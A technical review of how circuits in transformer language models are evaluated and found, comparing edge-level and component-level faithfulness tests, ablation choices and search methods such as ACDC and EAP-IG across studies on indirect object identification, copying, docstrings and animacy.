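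The small network with senders A, D and E shows how the two tests give different results. Its score is $2B + C + 0.5A$, where $B = A\times D$ and $C=\max(A,E)$. The full network scores 3.5.

| Edges in the circuit | Edge-level score | Source-level score |
|---|---|---|
| A→B, D→B, B→output | 2 | 2.5 |
| A→B, D→B, B→output, C→output | 2 | 3.5 |
| A→C, D→B, B→output, C→output | 1 | 3.5 |

The circuit in the second row includes the edge from C to the output but no edge into C, so C contributes nothing at edge level. Source-level evaluation still gives C its input, because the circuit includes A for a different reason. The circuit in the third row connects A to C instead of B, which halves its edge-level score. Source-level evaluation gives both circuits a full score, so it cannot show whether a circuit connects its components correctly.

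### Re-testing the indirect object circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) how much the choice of ablation procedure affected published scores. They compared seven earlier studies, no two of which had used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they ablated components, edges or whole paths, in the replacement values they used, and in whether they treated token positions separately.

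Wang and colleagues described the indirect object circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they tested it at the level of components. They kept each head's output at its listed positions and replaced all other head outputs with their means over prompts with three unrelated names. The circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference in this test. The test keeps some edges that the circuit leaves out, such as the direct edges from the Previous Token heads to the Name Movers.

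When Miller and colleagues kept only the listed edges, again at the listed positions and with mean values, the median prompt recovered close to 150% of the logit difference. The component-level test differs only in keeping extra edges, so together those edges must lower the logit difference when the circuit runs alone. One plausible cause is the connection from the Name Movers to the Negative Name Movers, which lower a name's logit once the Name Movers have written it. The circuit Wang and colleagues described therefore matches GPT-2 small less closely than the larger set of edges they tested.

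Resampling replacement values from individual three-name prompts gave lower scores than using means, though the difference was statistically significant only in the component-level test. Scores also rose steadily as more prompts went into the mean. A likely reason is that values from one prompt, or a mean over a few, still carry traces of particular wrong names, which averaging over many prompts mostly removes. Ignoring the circuit's token positions consistently lowered the scores.

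The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the ratio. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio of circuit to model. Miller and colleagues also calculated the ratio for each prompt and averaged those, which gave much higher numbers. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the ratios is 538%.

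Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and the scores of the middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points. Prompts that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") scored higher than those that mention it second. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others.

### The docstring circuit

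The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer attention-only model that completes Python documentation. A prompt defines a function with arguments such as `state, size, shape`, describes the first two, and ends with `:param`, and the model should continue with `shape`. Heimersheim and Janiak published the circuit in 2023. They tested it by keeping the circuit's heads at all token positions and resampling the other heads. The correct argument name then had the highest logit on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model.

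Miller and colleagues varied the same choices here, and some of the effects went the other way.

| Change to the test | Indirect object circuit | Docstring circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, components kept | 87% of logit difference | 58% of answers right |
| Only listed edges kept | higher, with a median well over 100% | lower with resampled values, higher with means |
| Resampled values instead of means | lower | much lower when only listed edges are kept |
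| Components or edges kept only at listed positions | higher | much lower |

The drop at the listed positions suggests that a significant part of the docstring circuit's computation happens at tokens its description leaves out. The table gives no general rule for converting a component-level score into an edge-level one. Scoring by components includes edges that are not in the circuit, which can make the circuit look better than it is, or worse if those edges work against the answer.

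Resampled values can push a model towards a wrong answer, as the 01 prompts do in the greater-than task. Miller and colleagues re-tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with means, it chose the right sport 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When they resampled from an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the inserted values pushed the model towards that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The original study aimed only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result does not refute it.

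### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the correct circuit of a trained language model independently of such tests, so Miller and colleagues also used Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. One program outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5.

The compiled transformer has two layers, but the program needs only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. That head also has an edge from the input, which it uses only for each token's position. Positions are the same on the clean and corrupted prompts, so resampling the edge changes nothing the head uses, and by this test the edge is not part of the circuit. Setting the edge to zero removes the positions, so by that test the edge is part of the circuit.

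Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but tested three search methods with resampled values, and none of the methods fully recovered it. Two of the methods scored components and then included every edge between two important ones. This can include the wrong edges even if the component scores are right, because two components may each matter while the edge between them does not. Miller and colleagues made both methods score edges and redefined the correct circuit by resampling. All three methods then recovered it perfectly. ACDC, one of the three, had also recovered the zero-ablation circuit perfectly when it used zeros.

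The same ambiguity applies to indirect object identification. Under zero ablation, the mechanism that decides to output a name counts as part of the circuit. Replacing activations with their means over three-name prompts preserves that mechanism's output, since those prompts also call for a name, so the test covers only how the model chooses between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task, so researchers should choose it to fit their question. They see less freedom in the other two choices, because a circuit that lists edges needs an edge-level test and one that lists token positions needs a test at those positions.

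### How ACDC removes edges

ACDC compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's over the whole vocabulary. It uses the *KL divergence*,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. Let $p_G$ be the full model's distribution and $p_H$ the distribution when only the edges in $H$ are clean. The search works as follows:

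1. Start with every edge in $H$.
2. Go through the receivers in order, from the output back towards the input.
3. For each receiver, try removing its incoming edges one at a time, starting with senders in later layers. Remove edge $e$ permanently if

$$D(p_G\,\|\,p_{H\setminus e})-D(p_G\,\|\,p_H)<\tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the experimenter sets.

Each trial tests whether an edge is necessary in a model that has lost every edge removed earlier. The order of removal can therefore determine which edges survive, as it does at an OR gate, and Conmy and colleagues report that it changed the results on one task.

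Small losses also accumulate, because every removal may add up to $\tau$. In the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the thresholds ranged from 0.00025 to 0.0016, but the finished circuits they used to choose those thresholds diverged from the full model by 0.24 to 0.50. (The formula printed in that study compares $\tau$ with the total divergence, but only a rule about the increase is consistent with these figures.)

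On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand. ACDC tends to miss components that make the right answer less likely, such as the Negative Name Movers. If the search uses the logit difference, removing such a component raises the score, so the component appears unnecessary. With the KL divergence, ACDC found these heads only at very small thresholds.

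### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find circuits for *literal sequence copying*, a form of induction. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, all of them single tokens. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the second occurrence of the five words with other random words, so there is no repetition to continue.

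The researchers asked whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare words. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the model's training text, matching the bands for word length, and added a control condition that samples from all the bands in proportion to frequency. They generated three independent datasets for each of the five conditions and searched for a circuit on each dataset in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The 75 searches took about 736 GPU-hours.

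| Model | Edges in the graph | Edges ACDC kept | Accuracy of the circuits | Accuracy of the shared core | Overlap of two circuits from the same band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

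Both accuracy columns come from edge-level tests. The *shared core* is the set of edges that ACDC kept in all five conditions. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The smallest model is only 30–67% accurate without any ablation, so its results are less reliable. The edge counts match a graph in which each head has a single input, so an edge into a head combines its query, key and value inputs.

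### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Bayat Makou and colleagues then scored the shared core at source level. Its accuracy rose from 0.12 to about 0.97 in Pythia-1.4B and by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M.

The extra accuracy comes from edges outside the core. A component in Pythia-1.4B has 197 outgoing edges on average, and a head in the first layer has 392. The core contains roughly 600 edges. If they came from 100 different components, source-level evaluation would keep about 20,000 edges. The core touches between 48% and 91% of the components in the circuits, depending on the model. Many of the edges that ACDC kept in only some conditions therefore start at a component in the core, and source-level evaluation restores all of those.

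The 85-point difference is for the core, which is an incomplete circuit. Full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already score 0.88 at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points to them. The problem with source-level evaluation is that it scores the core nearly as high as the whole model, even though the core fails the task seven times in eight.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main measure, with source-level scores as an upper bound. That bound holds for the core in the copying task but not for the indirect object circuit, where keeping the extra edges lowered the logit difference from well over 100% of the model's to about 87%. The two studies also use different measures. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot show when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does.

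### Different circuits that do the same job

The 75 circuits appear specialised when judged by their edges. Circuits from the same frequency band overlap more than circuits from different bands. The difference is small (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically reliable in every model. Larger models also seem to specialise more, since the core makes up a smaller share of their circuits.

Tests of what the circuits do suggest that they are more alike than their edges are. When a circuit from one dataset ran on another dataset from the same band, it kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy, even though the three circuits from a band sometimes had only 21% of their edges in common. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added to the core the edges that ACDC had kept for only one condition, accuracy on the other conditions improved 81–97% as much as on that condition. Adding an equal number of random edges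 improved accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. In models above 70M, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit.

Between 85% and 100% of the connections from previous-token heads to induction heads, which the induction mechanism predicts, were common to all conditions. Edges unique to one condition came disproportionately from heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. About 90% of these edges appeared in only one of the three searches for that condition.

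Every circuit also passed a necessity test. Removing the circuit's edges from the full model reduced accuracy to zero for 69 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. As with Senthil Kumar's circuits, the whole set of edges is necessary even though many of the individual edges may be replaceable.

The circuits were not always interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits found on the common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since ACDC kept more edges for rare words.

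The replacement value matters here too. When removed edges were replaced with zeros, the benefit of the condition-specific edges almost vanished in the three largest models, because those circuits barely worked. The searches had used resampled values, so they may have removed edges that carry information common to both prompts, like the position edge in the compiled model. With mean values, the benefit carried over to other conditions only 66% as well in Pythia-1.4B, though the gap was not statistically significant.

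The edge sets may differ because ACDC gives noisy results, because several minimal sets reproduce the behaviour equally well, or because the model contains separate routes that each produce the whole behaviour. The experiments support the first two explanations. To establish the third, researchers would have to ablate several of the circuits and compare the effects. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them, which raised accuracy by about 5 points. They also recommend running each circuit on the other conditions' prompts before concluding that two circuits work differently.

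A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave a similar result, with condition-specific edges carrying over to other bands at 94–99%. However, its circuits for rare words were not systematically larger, and it did not repeat the source-level comparison.

### A task with two real routes

Finding no different mechanisms would mean little if these methods could never detect them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two ways of reaching an answer, selected by a cue at the start of each prompt, and trained ten small four-layer transformers on it. With one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the prompt's last word and copy the word that followed it. With the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a table memorised during training.

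Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying and left the memorised rule intact, while ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. This check did not use ACDC, so it is independent evidence of two mechanisms.

The researchers then ran the same searches and comparisons on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Running a circuit on the other rule's prompts gave an accuracy of 0.58, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 0.5. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

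The control shows that the method can detect a difference as large as the one between attention and MLPs, in models built to have such a difference. It does not show that the method would detect a subtler difference in a pretrained model. In the copying experiments, the tests could also miss advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

### When to score components

Component-level scoring is appropriate when the claim is about components. If a researcher wants to know whether a group of heads contains everything needed for a behaviour, each head should keep all its connections, because the claim isn't about which connections matter. Component-level scoring also suits comparisons of which parts of a model different tasks use. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, found that different tasks share heads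 and MLPs much more than they share edges. Both comparisons are needed to show that the tasks have many components in common but connect them differently.

The gap between the two kinds of score should also shrink in models with few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which most weights are zero, so keeping a component brings few extra edges with it. The study set everything outside its circuits to the mean, and acknowledges that a stricter test would replace irrelevant components with any value they take on ordinary text. It argues that the weaker test is acceptable because unusual values should hurt performance more often than help it. It also found that ablating the parts considered relevant destroyed performance. The argument for the weaker test is less secure for circuits with components that work against the answer,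 because removing a signal can then raise the score.

One run can corrupt any set of edges, so saving compute is not a good reason to prefer component-level scoring. Recent search methods often score edges by default. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent by reinforcement learning to remove edges from GPT-2 small's graph. It scores the remaining circuit as $1 - D/D_{\text{cut}}$, where $D$ is the circuit's KL divergence from the full model and $D_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence with every edge cut. An empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

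### Separating edges by token position

Even an edge-level test can keep more than the circuit needs. In the copying study, ACDC made one decision per edge, so a kept edge stayed clean at every token. If two frequency bands used the same edge at different tokens, a circuit from one band would still work on the other, and the two circuits would look more interchangeable than they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked where along the prompt the shared edges mattered and found reliable but very small differences between bands. They say this check does not replace a search that treats positions separately.

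Haklay and colleagues developed such a search. Besides measuring cancellation between positions, they found that summing an edge's scores across tokens overstates edges with small effects at many tokens. For example, an edge with an effect of 1.5 at each of two tokens totals 3, so it ranks above an edge with an effect of 2 at a single token. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, ranking edges by their largest effect at any token instead of the sum changed 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.6% in a control.

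Their method also scores the connections within an attention head that run between tokens. To test how much a head at one token relies on an earlier token's value, they replace that single value with its corrupted version and recompute the head's output $z_h$. They then estimate the effect on the score as

$$\Delta m \approx (\tilde z_h - z_h)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_h}.$$

Recomputing the attention weights with one query or key vector replaced keeps the softmax inside the head exact. Only the estimated effect of the head's output on the rest of the model is a linear approximation.

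Prompts of different lengths have no common set of positions. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a *schema*, which divides every prompt into labelled spans. In the greater-than task, for example, the subject span can hold "war" or the longer "Black Plague". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the schemas and applied them to the prompts. When it also received information about which tokens most affected the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas.

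On indirect object identification (GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B) and a gender-bias task (Llama-3-8B), position-aware circuits matched the full model's top answer at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore position. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of that reduction comes from how edges are counted, because an edge kept at every token of a 12-token prompt counts 12 times.

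A schema requires the spans to appear in the same order in every prompt. If its labels distinguish the recipient from the subject, prompts beginning "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary" need separate circuits. Miller and colleagues found that the published indirect object circuit scores differently on these two kinds of prompt, so separate circuits may be more accurate here, though using them means splitting the data.

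## Small necessary sets and large sufficient sets: animacy circuits

A circuit's size depends on whether it is defined as a set of edges that reproduces a behaviour when everything else is corrupted, or as a set whose removal destroys the behaviour. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, measured both sizes for one behaviour in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Cutting 20 edges destroyed the behaviour in every model, while reproducing it took between 1,342 and 16,806 edges.

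### People and things after "by the"

The behaviour concerns animacy, the distinction between living beings and everything else. A word for a person is likely to follow "The victim was examined by the", while a word for a thing or an event is more likely to follow "The victim was blinded by the". The first prompt is the clean one and the second is the corrupted one.

GPT-5.4 supplied the nouns and verbs for 20,000 such pairs. The researchers dropped pairs that another model labelled implausible and pairs whose noun or verb took more than one token in any of the four models, leaving 9,532.

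Many words can complete each prompt, so the score is the average logit of a list of nouns for people minus the average logit of a list of nouns for things and events. Each list has 400 to 450 nouns. A model passes a pair if the score is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. The four models passed between 45% and 50% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The circuits come only from pairs that the model passed, so they do not explain its failures.

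### Estimating every edge from gradients

Punzo and colleagues ranked the edges with a gradient method. The simplest form of this method, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), makes a linear estimate of each edge's necessity from the gradient in the clean run. EAP fails where the measure is flat around that run, as at an OR gate. It also gives every edge a score of zero if the measure is the KL divergence from the unedited model, because that divergence is at its minimum in the clean run and its gradient there is zero.

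Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients, an older method for finding which input tokens matter. The result, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over a series of runs on blends of the two prompts:

$$\text{score}_{u\to v} = (z_u-\tilde z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\;\tilde e+\frac{i}{k}(e-\tilde e)} .$$

Here $e$ and $\tilde e$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $k$ is the number of blends. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough in practice, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP, however many edges the model has.

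Three small receivers show what the average corrects and what it leaves unclear. Suppose the senders' output is 0 on the corrupted prompt and changes in proportion as the embeddings move from one prompt to the other.

| Receiver | Clean contributions | Lost when one edge is cut | EAP | EAP-IG, five blends | EAP-IG, many blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,s)$ | $s=2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| $\min(1,s+t)$ | $s=t=1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
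| $\text{ReLU}(s+t-3)$ | $s=t=2$ | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the first row, EAP misses an edge that carries the whole output, and EAP-IG finds it. The other rows are an OR gate and an AND gate. With many blends, EAP-IG assigns half of the output to each edge into either gate, because all the senders move together along the path. A high score therefore means an edge takes part in the change from one prompt to the other, but it does not show whether the model needs that edge or has a replacement for it.

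The path can also mislead because the model has never seen a blend of two prompts, and a receiver may respond to a blend differently than to either prompt. Senthil Kumar compared his version of EAP-IG, which varies the edge gates instead of the embeddings, with exact single-edge patching on a small graph of GPT-2 small. The rank correlation was 0.545, versus −0.055 for a random ranking. That is high enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones, but not to trust the order of edges ranked close together.

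Hanna and colleagues found that, on six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits built from EAP-IG scores were at least as faithful as those built from EAP scores. Circuits built from exact single-edge patching were sometimes more faithful than both.

### Twenty edges and sixteen thousand

Punzo and colleagues merged each attention head's query, key and value inputs, so each of their edges replaces up to three edges in the usual graph. They scored each merged edge by summing the absolute scores of the edges it replaces. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges.

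To find a sufficient set, they kept the highest-ranked edges clean and corrupted the rest, keeping more edges until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores. They describe the test as patching the kept edges into a run on the corrupted prompt, and they base it on the complement ablation of Hanna and colleagues.

To find a necessary set, they started from the full model and cut edges from the top of the same ranking.

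| Model | Edges needed for 85% faithfulness | Faithfulness of that circuit | Faithfulness after cutting the top 20 edges | Lowest faithfulness after cutting any other tested set of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.031 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | 0.015 | 0.58 |

The sufficient circuit is 67 times as large as the necessary set in GPT-2 small and 840 times as large in Llama. It makes up 1.74% of the graph in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models.

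Cutting the top 20 edges reduced accuracy to between 2% and 11%, far below chance, because the values from the corrupted prompt push the model towards the wrong list of nouns.

The sufficient sizes are rough because Punzo and colleagues tried a fixed series of sizes, each about a third larger than the last in Qwen, and reported the first that passed. The choice of answer words affects the sizes more. When they replaced the common nouns with names of people, places and organisations and searched again, Llama reached 85% with 1,358 edges instead of 16,806, and 1,272 of the 1,358 were also in the larger circuit.

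### Random edges and other high-ranking edges

A set of several thousand edges might reproduce a behaviour just because it is large. As a control, Punzo and colleagues drew random edge sets of the same size, matched where possible for edge type and layer. The circuits beat these sets by 86 to 94 points of faithfulness. Subtracting that gap from the circuits' scores gives the random sets scores at or slightly below zero, so they recovered nothing. Cutting random edges from the full model also did little damage.

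Random edges are an easy baseline to beat, because most edges in a transformer hardly affect any one behaviour. A harder control compared the top 20 edges with other highly ranked edges. The researchers cut ranks 21–40, then 41–60, and so on to 200, as well as 100 sets of 20 edges sampled from the same range. No set came close to the damage from the top 20, but the most damaging still removed between 26% and 42% of the effect, so edges below the top 20 also contribute substantially.

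This control does not show how many of the 20 edges cause the damage, since every alternative set excludes all of them. One or two edges might account for most of it. A set of 20 edges is small enough to find out by testing every subset, which would take 1,048,576 runs. For the 1,342-edge circuit, testing every pair alone would take 899,811 runs.

### The search for a backup circuit

The backup heads for indirect object identification suggest that another route might produce the behaviour once the circuit is removed. Punzo and colleagues removed each circuit from the graph, re-ranked the remaining edges and searched them for a new circuit. The best new circuit in any model had a faithfulness below 0.0005. When they removed only the top 20 edges, the best new circuits reached 0.024 in GPT-2 small, 0.033 in Llama, 0.056 in Gemma and 0.016 in Qwen.

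These last figures nearly match the scores after cutting the same 20 edges because running the whole reduced graph, the largest circuit available to the search, is the same experiment as cutting those edges from the full model. A smaller circuit can score higher only by leaving out edges that work against the answer, so the search adds little to the earlier ablation.

An early cut would also not reveal backups that depend on the same early signal, because it removes that signal from both the main route and the backups. Removing the Name Mover heads exposed their backups because those heads come late, and the backups could still read the S-Inhibition heads' output. To look for backups of the late components, an experimenter would cut only the edges near the output and check whether other components then contribute more.

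Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup might need a different measure, different prompts or a much larger set of edges to show itself.

### Why the two sizes differ

The most important components were mostly MLPs, spread from the first layer to the last few, and MLP 0 was at or near the top in every model. The edge from the embeddings to MLP 0 had one of the highest scores. Later MLPs write the choice between people and things to the output, and MLP 0 contributes little to it directly. MLP 0 seems to prepare information about the verb that later components read.

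Edges into a component that feeds many later receivers are bottlenecks. In GPT-2 small, MLP 0 feeds 144 later receivers, and corrupting its input changes what all of them read from it.

A bottleneck can make a necessary set small and a sufficient set large. Consider a simple network in which the embeddings feed a hub through a single edge. The hub feeds 100 components, and each of them adds 0.01 to the score through its own edge to the output. The network has 201 edges and a clean score of 1.

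- Cutting the edge into the hub lowers the score to 0, so one edge forms a necessary set.
- A circuit that scores 0.85 needs that edge, plus 85 of the 100 components with an edge in and an edge out for each, which makes 171 edges.
- Keeping the top 20 edges gives at most 0.09, because the 19 edges left after the first one complete only nine routes.

Removing a small set of edges can therefore destroy a behaviour if the set cuts every route at one narrow point, but a set that reproduces the behaviour must include every edge along enough of the routes. The difference in size between the two sets grows as the model spreads the later computation more evenly.

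In this network, an edge's individual importance is also a poor guide to its importance in a set. The edge into the hub has an effect of 1 when an experimenter cuts it alone and 0 when it is the only edge kept. An edge out of the hub has an effect of 0.01 in the clean model and 0 once the edge into the hub is cut. A ranking gives each edge a single number, so it cannot represent these differences.

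### The same edge in the model and in the circuit

An edge's value can also change when the rest of the model is missing, as the comparison in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) showed. Its circuits kept between 1.2% and 3.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. For each edge $e$ in a circuit $C$ of the model $M$, the paper compared

$$D(p_M\,\|\,p_{M\setminus e}) \quad\text{and}\quad D(p_M\,\|\,p_{C\setminus e}),$$

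the distances from the model's normal predictions after removing the edge from the full model and from the circuit.

For the edges that mattered most to the model, the two distances increased together almost linearly. Edges that mattered only to the circuit had much smaller effects. The paper advises checking any finding about a circuit in the full model.

The comparison covered only edges that the search had kept, so it could not reveal important edges missing from the circuit. The search also produced different circuits from 12 random starting points. These circuits were about equally faithful, but two of them typically shared only 50–70% of the edges that appeared in either. The less important an edge is on its own, the more its inclusion may depend on the starting point.

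### Circuits small enough to check completely

An alternative to searching harder for a small sufficient set is to change the model until it has one. Senthil Kumar calls this *circuit condensation*, and it supplied the trained-down circuits whose single edges mostly failed the necessity test. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. Train a small set of added weights, so that the model's predictions through the remaining edges match those of the original model.
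4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task stays within 5 points of its starting value and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

The final circuits were smaller than EAP-IG circuits from the unmodified models in 30 of 32 task-model combinations, by an average factor of 8.1. The same loop without training gave circuits 7.4 times larger than the trained ones. The size of a sufficient set therefore depends largely on how a particular model distributes the computation, which training can change while the task stays the same.

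The four tasks respond differently to the three checks that small circuits allow.

| Task | Accuracy intact | Circuit cut | Same number of random edges cut | Edges that matter singly | Circuits with no smaller working subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 15% | 2 of 7 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 4% | none small enough to test |
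| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 12% | 6 of 6 |
| Docstring completion | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 3% | 3 of 6 |

Even cutting random edges lowers performance on the agreement task by 12 points. The circuits for this task have between 125 and 1,054 edges, so the random sets are also large and more likely to include useful edges.

The share of edges that are individually necessary depends strongly on circuit size. Every edge passed the necessity test in the median circuit of at most 8 edges, but none passed in the largest docstring circuit.

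The last column comes from the exhaustive subset tests on the 19 smallest circuits. Eight of these were larger than necessary, seven of them by only one to three edges. The comparable circuits in the unmodified models had at least 68 edges (median 416), too many to test every subset.

In 87% of the strong interactions between pairs of edges, cutting both edges caused a smaller loss than the sum of the losses from cutting each one alone. The paper's explanation is that one cut can remove most of the model's margin between the right and wrong answers, leaving less for another cut to remove. Two edges on the same route would also produce this pattern, but the paper's explanation is more general.

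All these results describe a retrained model. In 96 runs, the condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, and nearly all of its connections ranked highly in the original. The circuit is therefore good evidence of which connections the original uses, but retraining could have changed what those connections do.

### Keeping a component without its inputs

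A list of important components can fail as a circuit because the components lose the inputs they depend on. In the extreme case in edge-level tests, a component has no incoming edges in the circuit, so all its inputs are corrupted and it produces its corrupted output, as if the circuit had left it out. Hanna and colleagues repeatedly remove these components, and those with no outgoing edges, from their circuits until no such components remain.

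Partial starvation is harder to spot. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x-3)$ and ten senders each contribute 0.4 on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one, so the neuron outputs 1 on the clean prompt. Keeping eight of the ten edges lowers the output to 0.2, and keeping seven lowers it to 0. The neuron is then still in the circuit and its outgoing edges are still clean, but its output is the same as on the corrupted prompt. Thresholds like this may be another reason the animacy circuits need so many edges.

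How much a component depends on its surroundings also explains why some published sufficient sets are tiny. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counts individual neurons and single channels of attention heads as components. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, 53 components carried 90% of a typical prediction, 13 were necessary for it, and 8 were sufficient to produce it. To test sufficiency, Oskin kept the eight at one token position, set every other component at that position to zero and let the eight recompute. Eight random components did not produce the right token in any of 115 predictions.

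Here the sufficient set is smaller than the necessary one, the reverse of the animacy result. Much of the difference comes from the test, which zeroes components at a single position, so the remaining attention heads can still read intact keys and values from earlier tokens. The test also requires only the same top token, while the animacy test requires 85% of a difference in logits.

Tracing a prediction's dependencies all the way back brings in 1% to 3% of the model. Oskin describes this larger set as a test of necessity, not sufficiency. Listing what each component depends on does not guarantee that each receives enough input once everything else is removed.

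A sufficiency score can also be high when no signal could have passed through the circuit. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) found this in a model of the fruit fly's visual system, which is a recurrent network, not a transformer, with wiring taken from a map of the fly's neurons. In 16 of 20 cases, a small set of connections (median 4.5) reproduced the network's responses to moving patterns, but only 3 of those sets contained any path from the light sensors to the output. The removed connections still carried their average signal on the same film clip, which leaked the answer back into the network.

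### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Even if a circuit has complete paths, the replaced signals around it can distort its score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits with the same number of edges. They ran each circuit with resampled values outside it, and called a circuit better if it gave the full model's answer on more unseen prompts or, on the greater-than task, if it gave more valid years. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on separate prompts.

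Four search methods found circuits for four tasks that earlier work had studied by hand. Faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs. The average difference in quality was small, between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. Some disagreement is expected, because a small shift in probabilities near a tie can change the answer, while a larger shift elsewhere may not.

To find out whether the replaced signals caused the wrong choices, Geng and colleagues gave some of them back. They grouped the excluded edges by receiver, chose some of the receivers, and supplied the clean value on every excluded edge into those receivers. With the gates of the complement ablation and $r_v=1$ for a chosen receiver, the input becomes

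$$x_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v}\Big[g_{uv}\,z_u + (1-g_{uv})\big(r_v\, z^{\text{clean}}_u + (1-r_v)\,\tilde z_u\big)\Big],$$

where $z^{\text{clean}}_u$ is the sender's stored output from the unedited model and $\tilde z_u$ is the replacement value. Both circuits received clean values at the same receivers and kept their own edges, so only the signals around them changed.

Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that faithfulness ranked wrongly on both of two separate sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried ten random choices of receivers at each of five levels, from 80% of the eligible receivers down to 5%. They counted a pair as repaired only if a choice that corrected its ranking on one set of prompts also corrected it on the other. They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs overall and 60 at the 5% level, where the typical repair restored the inputs of a single receiver through 17 excluded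 edges.

The repairs suggest that a few missing inputs can determine which of two circuits looks better, which is consistent with starvation. An experimenter could use the same procedure on a single circuit to find the receivers that most need inputs from outside it, then test whether the edges carrying those inputs belong in the circuit.

The figure of 96 needs a baseline, because up to 50 random attempts per pair give many chances to reverse a narrow ranking. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often a restoration reverses a correct ranking. The test of which circuit is better also uses a run with corrupted surroundings. The circuit that gives the model's answers more often in that run need not be the one the intact model uses.
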